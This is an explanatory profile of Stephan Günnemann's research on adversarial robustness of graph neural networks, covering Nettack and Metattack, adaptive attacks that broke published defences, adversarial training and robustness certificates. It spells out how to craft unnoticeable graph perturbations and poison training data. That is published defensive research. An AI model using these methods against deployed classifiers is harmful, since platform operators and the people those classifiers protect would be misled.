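# Stephan Günnemann on adversarial robustness of graph neural networks and language models

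## Who Günnemann is and what he means by reliable machine learning

Stephan Günnemann is a computer scientist who studies how machine-learning models fail, especially when someone tampers with their data, and what researchers can prove about a model's behaviour beforehand. According to his profile at the Technical University of Munich (TUM), he has been a professor there since October 2016, holds the chair for data analytics and machine learning, and has been executive director of the Munich Data Science Institute since October 2020. He is also a founding director of the Konrad Zuse School of Excellence in Reliable AI (relAI), a graduate school in Munich. He and his co-authors won a best-paper award at KDD, a leading data-mining conference, for a 2018 paper on attacks against neural networks for graph data, and his group has since extended the work to language models. Nearly all of this work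 is joint, and other members of the group often led it.

He came to the subject from data mining. His doctoral thesis at RWTH Aachen University was on subspace clustering, the search for groups of records that resemble one another in only some of their attributes. After finishing it in 2012, he spent more than two years at Carnegie Mellon University and a few months at Siemens, then set up a research group at TUM in July 2015 with a grant from the German Research Foundation. His course titles roughly show how his interests moved. He taught "Mining Massive Datasets" in his first winter in Munich, "Robust Data Mining Techniques" in the summer of 2017, and "Robust Machine Learning" in the winter of 2025/26. In 2022 TUM gave him the Heinz Maier-Leibnitz Medal, its highest scientific award.

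TUM and Munich's other large university, LMU, opened relAI in July 2023 with eight master's students and 20 doctoral candidates (TUM, 2023). Günnemann ran it with the LMU mathematician Gitta Kutyniok. The school works on the mathematics of AI and on its use in medicine, robotics and algorithmic decision-making, and covers four themes in each area: safety, security, privacy and responsibility. Safety usually refers to unintended harm, security to deliberate harm, privacy to what can be learned from a model about the people in its training data, and responsibility to who is accountable for its decisions. Günnemann's research on attacks belongs mostly to security, but it also bears on safety, because a model that breaks when someone deliberately changes two or three data points might also break when the data contains an accidental error.

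### His public views

Günnemann gave his fullest public account of the field in an interview with TUM, which the Munich Center for Machine Learning (MCML) publicised on 20 February 2024 under the title *Stephan Günnemann About the Technology Behind AI*. For tasks such as designing drugs or materials, where software does not imitate a human skill, he prefers the term "machine learning" to "AI". Conventional automation follows a programmer's instructions, whereas a learned model gets its behaviour from data, and the resulting function is usually too complex for any one person to grasp. Most of the difficulty of making such models reliable comes from this complexity, because nobody can tell what a model will do next by inspecting its function.

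He thought Germany and Europe were excellent at research but behind in turning it into products. He attributed this partly to an investment culture that puts less venture capital into very young, risky companies than the American one does. He saw European companies as strong where reliability matters, as in autonomous driving and medicine. He said that decisions in these fields have to be truly correct, in contrast to language models like ChatGPT, so the technologies for them need much more development before practical use. The contrast with chatbots looks less sharp now than in early 2024. His own group has since taken up the safety of language models, and members of the group co-wrote a 2025 position paper on how researchers measure it.

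In the February 2024 interview, Günnemann also called the latest generative AI very impressive but said it was too soon to speak of true intelligence, because the methods did not yet fully cover deductive reasoning and planning. AI systems have since proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades, so the point about deduction no longer holds. He also mentioned a debate about whether such methods could ever produce true intelligence. Proofs alone will probably not settle that debate, because the answer depends on how intelligence is defined, and he had begun the interview by saying that it is difficult to define.

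Pruna AI, a company in Munich and Paris that makes AI models smaller and cheaper to run, named Günnemann as co-founder and chief strategist in its funding announcement of November 2024. Pruna AI (2024) lists three other founders, two of whom, Bertrand Charpentier and John Rachwan, are alumni of his group. Doll (2024) reported in *Pruna AI closes seed round* that the company raised 6.2 million euros from EQT Ventures and other investors. On 17 November 2026, TUM described the company's goal in *How a Startup is making AI faster and more sustainable* (2026) as keeping AI accessible to researchers and businesses, particularly in Europe. Günnemann had explained two of the techniques in this field on German public radio in March 2024, in a broadcast that MCML summarised in *Stephan Günnemann on How AI Can Be Made More Efficient and Sustainable* (2024). Pruning removes the parts of a network that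 contribute little to its output, and sparsification sets many of a network's numbers to zero so that the computer can skip them. Both techniques bear on reliability because they change the network, and what was proved about the original does not automatically hold for the changed version.

Günnemann does not seem to have taken a prominent public position on AI risk, regulation or a pause in development. When German media covered the dangers of AI in September 2026, the Munich researcher who appeared repeatedly in MCML's news listings was his colleague Björn Ommer.

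### Trust without explanation

When TUM's interviewer asked whether it was important to know how AI arrives at its decisions, Günnemann replied, "Isn't a human being, as an alternative to AI, the perfect black box?" He said that people often cannot fully explain their decisions either. He added that "explainable" really means understandable to a person, and that for some tasks a person lacks the expertise to understand the answer. If an algorithm designs a drug, he said, it may be enough to know that the drug has certain properties. But for a diagnosis in a clinic, he thought it important to know how the algorithm reached its result.

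He did not say why the two cases differ, but a plausible reason is that laboratories and clinical trials can test a drug, and the results do not depend on whether a chemist or a neural network proposed it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years without knowing how it worked. With a diagnosis, the doctor has to act on one patient, often before there is any outcome to compare it with, and reasons give the doctor something to check in the meantime.

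Under this argument, trust in an unexplained decision has to rest on verified behaviour. The comparison with people is weaker than it sounds. A patient can trust a surgeon without following her reasoning because she has passed exams and has a record, and other surgeons know roughly what kinds of mistakes surgeons make. A radiologist who has read a thousand scans correctly will not misread the next one because somebody imperceptibly altered a few pixels, but a neural network can. A high score on ordinary test data is therefore weaker evidence of reliability for a network than for a person, because the test samples typical cases, and the network may fail on rare cases or ones that only an adversary would construct.

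Research on robustness tries to supply the missing evidence by studying a model's worst-case behavior within a stated range of inputs. It does not require explaining how the model works inside, but it can verify only a fairly narrow property. A model is robust at an input if its prediction stays the same under every small change to that input. A wrong prediction that stays the same also meets this definition, so someone still has to check accuracy separately. Someone also has to decide which changes should count as small.

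### Graphs, networks and attackers

Much of Günnemann's work on robustness concerns graphs. A graph is a set of objects, called nodes, and the links between them, called edges. In a citation graph, the nodes are scientific papers, and an edge joins two papers if one cites the other. In a social network, the nodes are accounts and the edges are friendships. Each node usually also has features, such as the words in a paper. In *node classification*, the standard task, a model is given the labels of some nodes, such as a paper's field, and has to predict the labels of the rest.

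A *graph neural network* (GNN) does this by letting each node draw on its neighbours. In a simple version, one layer of the network replaces a node's features by an average over the node and everything it links to:

hᵥ = σ( W · (xᵥ + Σ xᵤ) / (dᵥ + 1) )

Here xᵥ stands for the features of node v, the sum runs over its neighbours u, and dᵥ is the number of neighbours. W is a table of weights that the network learns, and σ is a simple non-linear function, such as one that sets negative numbers to zero. A second layer repeats the step on the first layer's output, so that information from neighbours of neighbours also reaches v. The averaging helps because linked nodes tend to be alike. For example, a paper that cites mostly biology is probably about biology, even if its own text is ambiguous.

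It also gives an attacker a way to change the model's prediction. Suppose, in a toy case, that every paper has a single feature between −1 and 1, and that the model labels a paper "biology" if the average over the paper and its neighbours is above zero and "physics" if it is below. The paper under attack has the value 0.5, five of its neighbours have the value 1, and one has −1. The sum is 4.5 over seven papers, so the average is about 0.64 and the label is biology. If the attacker adds links to five physics papers with the value −1, the sum falls to −0.5 and the label changes to physics, even though the paper's text is unchanged.

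Such a change is an *adversarial perturbation*, a small alteration of the data chosen to make a model go wrong. Researchers define "small" by setting the attacker's *budget*, the largest number of changes the attacker may make. For a graph, the budget typically limits how many edges the attacker can add or remove, and sometimes how many features the attacker can alter. The budget is partly a guess about what a real attacker could do unnoticed. It also helps rule out changes that alter the correct label. A paper with enough new citations to physics might really have become a physics paper, and a model would then be right to change its label.

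Attacks also differ in timing. In an *evasion attack*, the attacker changes only the model's inputs after training. In a *poisoning attack*, the attacker changes the data before training, so the model learns the wrong thing. Poisoning is harder to compute because the attacker would have to retrain the model for each candidate change to know exactly how much damage it does. The two settings are usually easy to separate for images, but less so for node classification. There, the training graph often already contains the nodes whose labels the model will later predict, so one fake link can affect both training and prediction.

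### Two bounds on robustness

Researchers want to know whether any perturbation within a given budget changes a given model's prediction for a given node. Testing every perturbation is infeasible, because a graph with 2,500 nodes has about three million pairs of nodes, and an attacker who may add or remove five edges has more than 10³⁰ possible combinations. Researchers therefore use two complementary approaches.

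An attack is a search for a perturbation that changes the model's prediction. If it finds one within the budget, the prediction for that node is not robust at that budget. If it finds none, the prediction may still not be robust, since a stronger attack might have succeeded. Attacks therefore give only an upper bound on a model's robustness. A *robustness certificate* is a proof that no perturbation within the budget changes the prediction. Because the exact calculation is usually infeasible, most certificates rely on conservative simplifications and fail to cover some nodes that are in fact robust, so they give a lower bound on the model's robustness.

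The toy case can be worked out exactly. Adding or removing one link lowers the sum by at most 1, so four changes leave it at 0.5 or more and five can push it below zero. The prediction therefore withstands exactly four changes. An attacker who links only to papers with the value −0.5 would need ten links to flip the label, and would conclude that the prediction might withstand as many as nine. An overcautious certificate that allows for a drop of 2 with every change could guarantee the label for only two. Both results are correct bounds, and the true figure lies between them.

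Nobody knows the true figure for a real model, and researchers usually report the two bounds as shares of a test set. Suppose a model labels 100 nodes correctly. If the best known attack with a budget of five edges flips 40 of them, at most 60 are robust, and if a certificate covers 25, at least 25 are. The remaining 35 are undecided until someone finds a stronger attack or a tighter proof. A weak attack is more dangerous than a loose certificate because it makes a model look safer than it is, and someone may then deploy it. A loose certificate makes a model look worse than it is, which mostly means lost opportunity.

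## 2018 to 2026: attacks on graph neural networks and tests of their defences

By 2018 researchers knew that slight changes to an image could make a neural network misclassify it, but hardly anyone had tried to attack neural networks for graphs. It was unclear whether these would be harder to mislead than image classifiers, because a prediction can draw on many nodes, or easier, because one false link might affect predictions about many nodes at once. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018), which won the award at KDD, tested this with an attack called Nettack.

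### How Nettack works

Nettack alters the features and links of certain *attacker nodes* to change the predicted label of one node, the *target*. In a direct attack, the target is the only attacker node. In an influencer attack, the attacker controls other nodes instead. For example, a fraudster might hijack a few accounts to make a platform misclassify another account that he does not control. This can work because a two-layer network classifies a node using information from its neighbours and their neighbours as well as its own.

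Each added or removed link and each changed feature uses one unit of the budget. A person can judge whether a change to an image is visible, but nobody can inspect a graph with thousands of links by eye, so Zügner and colleagues added two tests meant to keep the changes unnoticeable.

One test limits changes to the *degree distribution*, which is how many nodes have one link, how many have two, and so on. In many real networks, the number of nodes with d links falls off roughly as d^(−α). The test checks whether a single value of α fits the original and altered graphs together almost as well as two separate values do, and rules out any change for which it doesn't. The threshold is so strict that two samples from the same distribution would fail 95% of the time.

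The other test concerns features, which in a citation graph are the words in each paper's abstract. The attacker may always remove a word, but may add one only if it goes with the words already there. For a paper with the set of words S, the test computes

p(i | S) = (1/|S|) · Σ Eᵢⱼ / dⱼ

where the sum runs over the words j in S. Eᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j occur together in some paper and 0 otherwise, and dⱼ is the number of different words that occur together with j. The attacker may add word i if p is more than half of the highest value it could take for that paper. Dividing by dⱼ means that very common words, which occur with almost everything, count for little. Without this test, the algorithm added "david" to papers on neural networks and "chemical" to papers on probabilistic models.

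To avoid retraining the network for every candidate change, Nettack uses a simpler stand-in model:

Z = softmax(Â² X W)

X is the table of features, with one row per node. Â is a table of averaging weights. Its entry for nodes u and v is 1/√((dᵤ + 1)(dᵥ + 1)) if they are linked or are the same node, and 0 otherwise, where dᵤ and dᵥ are their numbers of links. Multiplying X by Â mixes each node's features with those of its neighbours, and multiplying by Â² does this twice, as two layers would. W is a table of learned weights that turns the mixed features into one score per class. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities, which Z lists for every node. A standard *graph convolutional network* (GCN), one of the most common GNNs, has the same form except for a non-linear function between the two layers. Leaving that function out makes it easy to calculate exactly how one change affects the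 target's scores.

The algorithm then searches greedily. For each change that the budget and the two tests permit, it computes the target's highest score for a wrong class minus its score for the original class. It makes the change that raises this difference most, then repeats the search on the altered graph until it has used up the budget. Nettack may not find the strongest attack, because a greedy search can miss changes that only work in combination.

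A toy case with one averaging step and the same labelling rule as before (biology above zero, physics below) shows the procedure. The target scores +0.2 and its two neighbours +1 each, so the average is 2.2/3, or about +0.73. Deleting one of its links would lower the average to +0.60, while a new link to a paper scoring −1 would lower it to +0.30, so the attacker adds the link. A second such link brings the average to +0.04 and a third to −0.13, which flips the label. (If the attacker may also delete links, the greedy choice at the third step is to cut one of the original two, which gives −0.20.)

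Finally, the researchers train a new network on the altered graph and check its prediction for the target. This is a poisoning attack because the changes come before training. The new network is a full GCN, not the stand-in, so the attack succeeds only if its effect carries over from the stand-in to the GCN.

### Results, and an attack on the whole graph

Zügner and colleagues tested Nettack on three graphs of 1,222 to 2,810 nodes: the citation graphs Cora-ML and Citeseer, and PolBlogs, which maps links between American political blogs. In each of five random splits of the data, they picked 40 targets that the stand-in model had classified correctly: the ten it was most confident about, the ten it was least confident about and 20 at random. The budget was the target's number of links plus two. The table shows the share of targets that a retrained GCN classified correctly.

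| | Cora-ML | Citeseer | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Random links to nodes of other classes | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Nettack, altering only neighbours | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| Nettack, altering the target | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

The direct attack made nearly every prediction wrong. It also carried over to DeepWalk, which does not use graph convolutions, and there the share of correct predictions on Cora-ML fell from 0.82 to 0.02. The influencer attack, which controlled five random neighbours of the target, did much less harm and on Cora-ML was weaker than adding random links to the target. The attacker knew the whole graph in these tests, but direct attacks still did significant damage in others where the attacker saw only a tenth of it.

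In *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, Zügner and Günnemann (2019) attacked all of a network's predictions at once. Their method, Metattack, treats the graph as a setting of the training procedure. It traces back through every training step to calculate how a small change to each link would affect the network's errors after training. It then adds or removes the link whose change would do the most damage. Changing 5% of the links raised a GCN's error rate on Cora-ML from 16.6% to 24.5%. On Citeseer, the attack made the GCN less accurate than a simple model that ignores the links. The harm came almost entirely through training. In one test on Cora-ML with a quarter of the links changed, a network trained on the clean graph reached 83% accuracy on the poisoned one, while a network trained on the poisoned graph reached 52% on the clean one.

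### Whether the correct label changes too

Every changed prediction counts as an error in these results, even though the new links may also have changed the node's correct label. In the toy case, three of the target's five links lead to physics papers when its label flips.

The group later raised this objection itself. In *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (2023), Gosch, Sturm and colleagues pointed out that most nodes in real graphs have few links, so even a small budget lets an attacker replace a node's whole neighbourhood. Preserving the degree distribution does not prevent this, because an attacker who keeps swapping the endpoints of two random links can rewire an entire graph without changing that distribution.

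Nobody can say for certain which label a paper in Cora-ML should have after its links are changed. Gosch and colleagues therefore generated artificial graphs with 1,000 nodes and two classes, for which they knew the probability of every link and feature. This let them calculate a node's most probable label before and after an attack, which is the best prediction any model can make. They set the probability of a link at 0.63% between nodes of the same class and 0.15% between nodes of different classes, to resemble the citation graph Cora.

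In one version of these graphs, the best possible accuracy was 68% from the features alone and 92% from the features and links together. Adding a single link to the other class changed the most probable label of 9% of nodes. Adding four links changed it for 67%, and using Nettack's full budget, the node's degree plus two, changed it for 99%. Fewer labels change as the features become more informative. In a version where the features alone allowed 99% accuracy, the same budget changed the most probable label of only 9% of nodes.

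The networks also made the opposite mistake of keeping the old label when the most probable label had changed, which the paper calls over-robustness. In one setting, this accounted for 30% of a GCN's measured robustness against a weak attack. Something similar probably happens on real graphs. On Cora-ML, half of the papers with a single link kept their predicted label even after a weak attack had linked them to more than ten papers of one other class.

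So the 0.01 for Cora-ML does not mean that the network was wrong about 99% of the targets. But changed labels do not fully explain Nettack's success. On the artificial graphs, the most probable label does not depend on which node of the other class the attacker links to. If that is roughly true of PolBlogs, which also has two classes, random links and Nettack changed the correct label about equally often. The GCN kept the original label for 36% of targets under random links but for only 6% under Nettack. On that assumption, it gave two different answers for the remaining 30% although the correct answer was the same, so one of them must have been wrong. Gosch and colleagues also found genuine adversarial examples within the same budgets, and under strong attacks the ranking of models by robustness stayed consistent after they corrected for changed labels.

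### Defences under adaptive attack

Other researchers responded to these attacks with dozens of defences. In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, a paper at the 2022 NeurIPS conference, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023) surveyed 49 of them and found that almost none had been tested against an *adaptive attack*, one designed with full knowledge of the defence. Researchers had usually computed an attack against an ordinary GCN, often with Nettack or Metattack, and then given the altered graph to the defended model. Such a test shows only that the defence stops changes chosen to fool a different model.

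These tests were especially misleading because some defences were modelled on the same attacks that later tested them. Their designers had noticed a difference between the links Nettack added and ordinary ones, and built a filter for it. For example, Jaccard-GCN deletes links between nodes with dissimilar features. An attacker who knows this can add links between nodes that are similar enough to pass. The first working attack on Jaccard-GCN took about half an hour to develop.

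The SVD-GCN defence replaces the table of links with an approximation that keeps only its dominant patterns, which removes most of Nettack's changes. Mujkanovic and colleagues took three days to break it. They estimated how well each possible link would survive the approximation and used their allowed changes on those that would. Changes equal to 2% of the links reduced accuracy on Cora-ML to below 24%.

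They tested seven defences in this way, covering the main approaches, and chose them before running any experiments. They tuned the defences' settings to make them as robust as possible without losing ordinary accuracy. They mostly measured robustness by plotting the model's accuracy against the attacker's budget and taking the area between that curve and the accuracy of a model that ignores the links. On average, the adaptive attacks reduced robustness by 40%. Almost half of the defences did worse than an undefended GCN, and most of the others were about level with it. GRAND, which trains on randomly altered data, and Soft-Median-GDC, which replaces the average over neighbours with a kind of median, kept some advantage in some settings. Soft-Median-GDC, which came from Günnemann's own group, was also less robust than first reported.

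The main tests used only two small citation graphs, so the 40% may not hold elsewhere. The seven defences could also be weaker than the tests showed, because attacks give only an upper bound on robustness. Mujkanovic and colleagues did not test *adversarial training*, in which a model learns from attacked inputs. They argued that it needs a clean graph, which a victim of poisoning does not have, and that an adaptive poisoning attack on it would take a great deal of computation, because the attacker would have to trace the effect of the poisoning through all the attacks carried out during training. They also suspected that the gains reported so far came from something else, and thought the question needed a paper of its own.

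### Adversarial training

That paper came the next year. Adversarial training looks for model weights θ that do well on the worst graph within the budget:

min over θ of max over G̃ in B(G) of Σ ℓ(f_θ(G̃)ᵢ, yᵢ)

Here B(G) is the set of graphs an attacker can make from the clean graph G, f_θ(G̃)ᵢ is the prediction for node i on the altered graph G̃, yᵢ is the correct label, and ℓ measures the error. In practice, the program attacks the current model at each training step and then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the attacked graph.

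Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, showed a basic flaw in earlier evaluations, which tested evasion attacks on nodes that had been in the training graph with their labels hidden. A model could therefore store the clean graph and use it instead of the graph it received at test time. It would withstand every attack without having learned anything useful about attacks.

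Something similar had happened in practice. Earlier work combined adversarial training with *self-training*, in which a first model predicts the missing labels on the clean graph and a second model is trained on those predictions. The second model's training data therefore included labels for the test nodes that were predicted before any attack. When Gosch and colleagues separated the two techniques, they found that most of the gain came from self-training, and that adversarial training alone sometimes made the model less robust.

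They therefore kept the test nodes out of the training graph. They also limited both the total number of changes and the changes at each node, usually to half the node's number of links. Earlier attacks on the whole graph had only a total limit, often more than a hundred times the average number of links per node, and could rewire many nodes completely. The limit per node partly answers the objection about changed labels, and it also matters for training. On a small example graph, a model trained without it learned to ignore the links almost entirely, which made it robust to false links but removed the reason to use a graph neural network.

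The best results came from GPRGNN, a network that learns how much weight to give to nodes at each distance, whereas a GCN uses a fixed scheme. On Citeseer, with an attack budget of 25% of the test nodes' links, adversarial training raised accuracy from 45.3% to 56.2% for a GCN and from 50.8% to 70.1% for GPRGNN. Soft-Median-GDC reached 61.5%. Without an attack, the adversarially trained GPRGNN scored 73.7%, slightly more than the GCN's 72.0%, so robustness did not reduce accuracy there. On Squirrel, a graph in which linked nodes often have different labels, the more robust model was less accurate without an attack (37.8% against 42.0%) but more accurate under attack (33.8% against 15.8%).

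Unlike most earlier defences, these models faced attacks computed directly against them. But the attacks were of the same kind as those used in training, and a different kind might do more damage. When the researchers lifted the limit per node, the GPRGNN's accuracy on Citeseer dropped from 70.1% to 60.9%, still well above the standard GCN's 38.0%.

### Graph transformers and the 2026 benchmark

Newer models called graph transformers let every node use information from every other node, linked or not. They receive information about the links separately, for example as the number of steps between two nodes. This made them hard to test, because most strong attacks temporarily treat a link as a number between 0 and 1 and calculate whether to raise or lower it. That calculation doesn't work with a step count, which jumps from one whole number to the next.

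In *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* (2024, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025), Foth, Gosch and colleagues got around this by building smooth versions of five such models, which match the originals on any real graph and fill in the values between. For example, Graphormer learns one list of numbers for nodes with two links and another for nodes with three. For a node with "2.4 links", the smooth version blends 60% of the first list with 40% of the second. They found some of the models extremely fragile, in some cases more so than older GNNs. On two datasets that represent news stories by the accounts that spread them, an attacker who injected extra nodes could halve a model's accuracy by changing 2% of the links. Adversarial training with the new attacks made the models much more robust, and sometimes more robust than older GNNs trained in the same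 way. This fits the GPRGNN result that a flexible model can be fragile after ordinary training and still gain the most from adversarial training.

Researchers still use Nettack as a standard of comparison. In May 2026, Ngo, Alom and colleagues compared seven attacks and eight defences in about 453,000 experiments in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*. None of these researchers belongs to Günnemann's group, though several had developed GOttack, one of the rival attacks. On three citation graphs, where linked nodes tend to share a label, Nettack was the strongest attack on undefended models, with an average rank of about 1.65 out of seven. On two graphs where linked nodes tend to have different labels, it was second worst, with an average rank of 5.48, and against defended models it came last, at 6.10. With one change per target on Squirrel, one of these two graphs, Nettack fooled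 a GCN in about 2% of cases, while FGA, a simpler gradient-based attack, did so in 62%. Only three of the attacks finished within 120 hours on a graph of 169,000 papers, and Nettack was not one of them.

In their benchmark, Ngo and colleagues also criticised the way the 2018 study chose its 40 targets, which most later work copied, because the selection includes few nodes with many links, and these are harder to attack. Each of the seven attacks changed the predicted label of only 5% to 28% of such nodes, even without a defence. In 2018, Nettack had made a GCN misclassify about 95% of targets with more than a hundred links. Much of the difference probably comes from the number of changes allowed. Ngo and colleagues allowed one to five per target, while the 2018 limit grew with the number of links and would have allowed 102 for a node with a hundred. The smaller limit is more realistic for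 a well-connected account on a social network, and changes within it are less likely to alter the account's correct label.

Defences did much better in this benchmark than in the 2022 tests. GNNGuard, which ignores links between nodes that look dissimilar, held the average error rate on the citation graphs to between 5% and 6% when the attacker could make one change. Mujkanovic and colleagues had found GNNGuard and six other defences less robust than reported. The results are compatible because Ngo and colleagues assumed that attackers do not know which defence they face, and did not test attacks tailored to a defence. GNNGuard may therefore be useful against an attacker who does not know about it, but it protects much less against one who does.

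## 2019 to 2026: guarantees of robustness and estimates of uncertainty

Most defences against Nettack and similar attacks proved weak once the attacker knew about them. A robustness certificate avoids this problem because it covers every attacker who stays within the budget, including one who knows the model. Zügner and Günnemann (2019) introduced the first certificates for graph convolutional networks in *Certifiable Robustness and Robust Training for Graph Convolutional Networks*. These certificates covered changes to node features, such as adding or removing words in a paper, but not to links.

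### Certificates for features and links

Each feature is 0 or 1, depending on whether a paper contains a given word. The attacker may flip up to Q features in total, at the target or at any node within two links of it, since the network has two layers. (A second limit applies to each single node.) For every class y other than the predicted class y*, the certificate depends on the smallest lead that the attacker can leave:

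m(y) = min over X̃ of [ f(X̃)_y* − f(X̃)_y ]

Here X̃ is any table of features the attacker can produce, and f gives the target's score for each class. If m(y) is above zero for every other class, the attacker cannot change the prediction.

Finding this minimum exactly is infeasible because there are too many combinations of features and the network uses a non-linear function that sets negative numbers to zero. Zügner and Günnemann therefore solved an easier problem whose minimum is never higher than the true one. For each unit inside the network, they calculated the lowest and highest input it could receive under any permitted change. If that range includes zero, the easier problem lets the unit's output lie anywhere between the true function and a straight line joining its two end points. For example, if the input can range from −1 to 3, an input of 0 produces exactly 0 in the real network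 but anything from 0 to 0.75 in the easier problem. The easier problem also lets features take any value between 0 and 1. These changes make the problem linear, so computers can solve it quickly.

The easier problem includes the real network's behaviour among its options, so if its minimum is positive, the real network's minimum is positive too. Allowing fractional features does not weaken this guarantee, because the easier problem always has a best solution in which every feature is 0 or 1. The method also produces a candidate attack, and if that attack changes the real network's prediction, this proves the node is not robust.

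The table shows the results for a budget of 12 feature changes.

| | Cora-ML | Citeseer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified nodes, ordinary training | 54% | 17% | 15% |
| Certified nodes, robust training | 91% | 76% | 63% |
| Accuracy on unlabelled nodes, ordinary training | 83% | 67% | 86% |
| Accuracy on unlabelled nodes, robust training | 83% | 68% | 86% |

After ordinary training, the candidate attacks succeeded against about a quarter of the nodes on Cora-ML and two thirds on Citeseer at this budget. At most 30% of nodes remained undecided at any budget, so the low figures mostly reflect fragile networks rather than a loose proof. Robust training adds a penalty whenever the guaranteed lead at a node is too small. It includes unlabelled nodes but requires a smaller lead for them, since the network's predictions there may be wrong.

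*Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations* (Bojchevski and Günnemann, 2019) certified robustness to changes in links, using a connection to PageRank, which ranks web pages by the links between them. Each of these early certificates covered changes to either features or links, and worked only for a small class of models.

### Voting over randomly altered copies

Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020), in *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*, removed both restrictions with *randomized smoothing*, which other researchers had developed mainly for continuous data. The method classifies many randomly altered copies of the input and returns the most common class. The proof uses only the share of copies assigned to that class, so it works for any classifier.

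Suppose the computer flips each bit of the input with probability 0.1, and the attacker can change one bit. The noise affects all the other bits in the same way before and after the attack, so only the attacked bit matters. Before the attack, 90% of the copies have that bit's original value and 10% have the opposite one. After the attack, these shares are reversed. Any particular copy with the original value becomes nine times rarer (0.9/0.1 = 9), and any with the opposite value becomes nine times more common.

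If the majority class wins 98% of the copies before the attack, the certificate assumes the worst about which copies these are. It supposes that the class wins every copy with the original value, which is 90% of the total, and that only the other 8 percentage points come from copies with the opposite value. The attack shrinks the 90% to 10% and multiplies the 8% by nine:

0.1 + 9 × 0.08 = 0.82

The class keeps at least 82% of the votes, so the prediction is certified. If it had won only 94%, the worst case would be 0.1 + 9 × 0.04 = 0.46, which is not a majority, so the prediction would not be certified. It might still be robust, because a real classifier's wins are unlikely to fall in the worst possible way. Certification requires about 94.4% of the votes for one changed bit and about 99.4% for two.

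More noise makes certification easier but can destroy the data. Flipping every possible link in Cora-ML with a probability of just 1% would add about 28 random links per node, while the average node has six. Bojchevski and colleagues therefore used separate probabilities for deleting existing links and adding new ones. Suppose the computer deletes links with probability 0.6 and adds them with probability 0.001, so that each node gains only about three random links. If the attacker adds a link, the share of copies without it falls from 99.9% to 60%. That is a factor of only 1.67, so a majority of 84% is enough for a certificate.

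The number of cases in the calculation grows with the number of changes but not with the size of the graph. The guarantee holds only for the vote, not for the original network. The vote share is also an estimate from a sample, so a certificate has a small chance of being wrong, which the user sets in advance.

### An exact certificate against false labels

These certificates assume a network that has already been trained. A proof against poisoning has to cover every network that training on poisoned data could produce. Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues achieved this for false training labels in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024) by studying very wide networks, whose training is easier to describe.

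Their method uses a table called the *neural tangent kernel*, with one number for each pair of nodes:

Qᵢⱼ = E[ ⟨∇fᵢ, ∇fⱼ⟩ ]

∇fᵢ lists how the output for node i responds to a small change in each of the network's weights. The angle brackets multiply two such lists entry by entry and add up the results, and E is the average over random starting weights. Roughly, Qᵢⱼ measures how far a training step on node j moves the output for node i. In an ordinary network these numbers drift during training, but in the limit of infinite width they stay fixed. With a suitable error measure, training then gives the same result as a *support vector machine*, an older and simpler type of classifier. With two classes, written +1 and −1, it predicts the label of node t from the sign of

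pₜ = Σ yᵢ αᵢ Qₜᵢ

where yᵢ is the label of training node i and αᵢ is the weight that training gives it. The kernel depends on the features and links but not on the labels, so an attacker who changes only labels cannot alter it.

The attacker chooses the labels, and training then determines the weights αᵢ. Sabanayagam and colleagues added the conditions that the weights must meet at the end of training to the attacker's problem as constraints, which avoids retraining for every choice of labels. The resulting problem contains products of two unknowns, such as yᵢαᵢ. Because yᵢ can only be +1 or −1, a few linear inequalities can force a new variable to equal each product exactly. This gives a *mixed-integer linear program*, a problem with linear conditions in which some variables must be 0 or 1. A standard solver finds the lowest lead that the attacker can leave. The derivation uses no approximations,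 so the method can determine for every node whether it is robust.

Their main tests used two-class versions of several graphs. The one based on Cora-ML had 20 labelled nodes, so a 5% budget allowed one false label. With one false label, 79% of nodes were correctly classified and certified for APPNP (a GNN that uses PageRank), 53% for GraphSAGE (another GNN) and 23% for a network that ignores links. With four false labels, no node could be certified for any model.

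In those calculations, the attacker could choose different false labels for each target, although a network is usually trained only once. Sabanayagam and colleagues therefore calculated how many predictions survive when the same false labels are used for the whole test set. For a GCN, this was 86% of predictions with one false label, 56% with two, 47% with three and more than 40% with four. A fifth false label did no further damage. Similar plateaus appeared on other graphs, and nobody has explained them. Links helped against small numbers of false labels, whereas attackers exploit them when attacking the graph itself. No GNN was the most robust on every graph.

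All these results are for infinitely wide networks. For a real network whose narrowest layer has w units, the output differs from the support vector machine's by at most a constant times ln(w)/√w, with a probability that approaches 1 as w grows. The factor ln(w)/√w is about 0.6 for 32 units, the width of the GCNs in the 2019 feature tests, and about 0.2 for 1,000. The guarantee therefore applies to a real network only at nodes where the lead is larger than this difference in output, which may exclude many nodes at ordinary widths.

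The other limit is size, because the program has three yes-or-no variables for every labelled node and can take exponentially long to solve. Sabanayagam and colleagues could handle graphs about the size of Cora-ML or Citeseer if few nodes were labelled. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the practical maximum as 100 to 200 training labels.

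### Larger graphs, poisoned links and backdoors

Gosch and colleagues used a different method, which is not exact but works for networks of any width. They split the training labels into many parts, train a separate network on each part, and combine the networks' predictions by vote. A false label is in only one part, so it can change only one vote. If 80 networks vote 55 to 20 for a class over its closest rival, each false label can reduce the lead of 35 by at most two, so 17 false labels cannot change the result. The same argument works for links if the links are split instead.

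This idea came from image classification, where the CIFAR-10 collection has 50,000 labelled training images to divide. Graphs usually have far fewer labels. When Gosch and colleagues split the labels of Cora-ML into 80 parts, the vote was only about 40% accurate, compared with 79% for a single GCN. Splitting the links into more than 50 parts left hardly any connections in each. A network that ignores links is immune to false ones, so a certificate for links is useful only if it guarantees more accuracy than such a network achieves.

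They solved this by letting each network fill in its own part of the data before training. The network spreads the few known labels along the links, trains a first model, and uses that model's most confident predictions as extra labels. To make up for missing links, it connects nodes that probably belong to the same class. Each network uses only its own part, so a poisoned item still affects only one vote. Accuracy without an attack rose to around 80% when the labels were split, 76% when the links were split, and 67% when both were.

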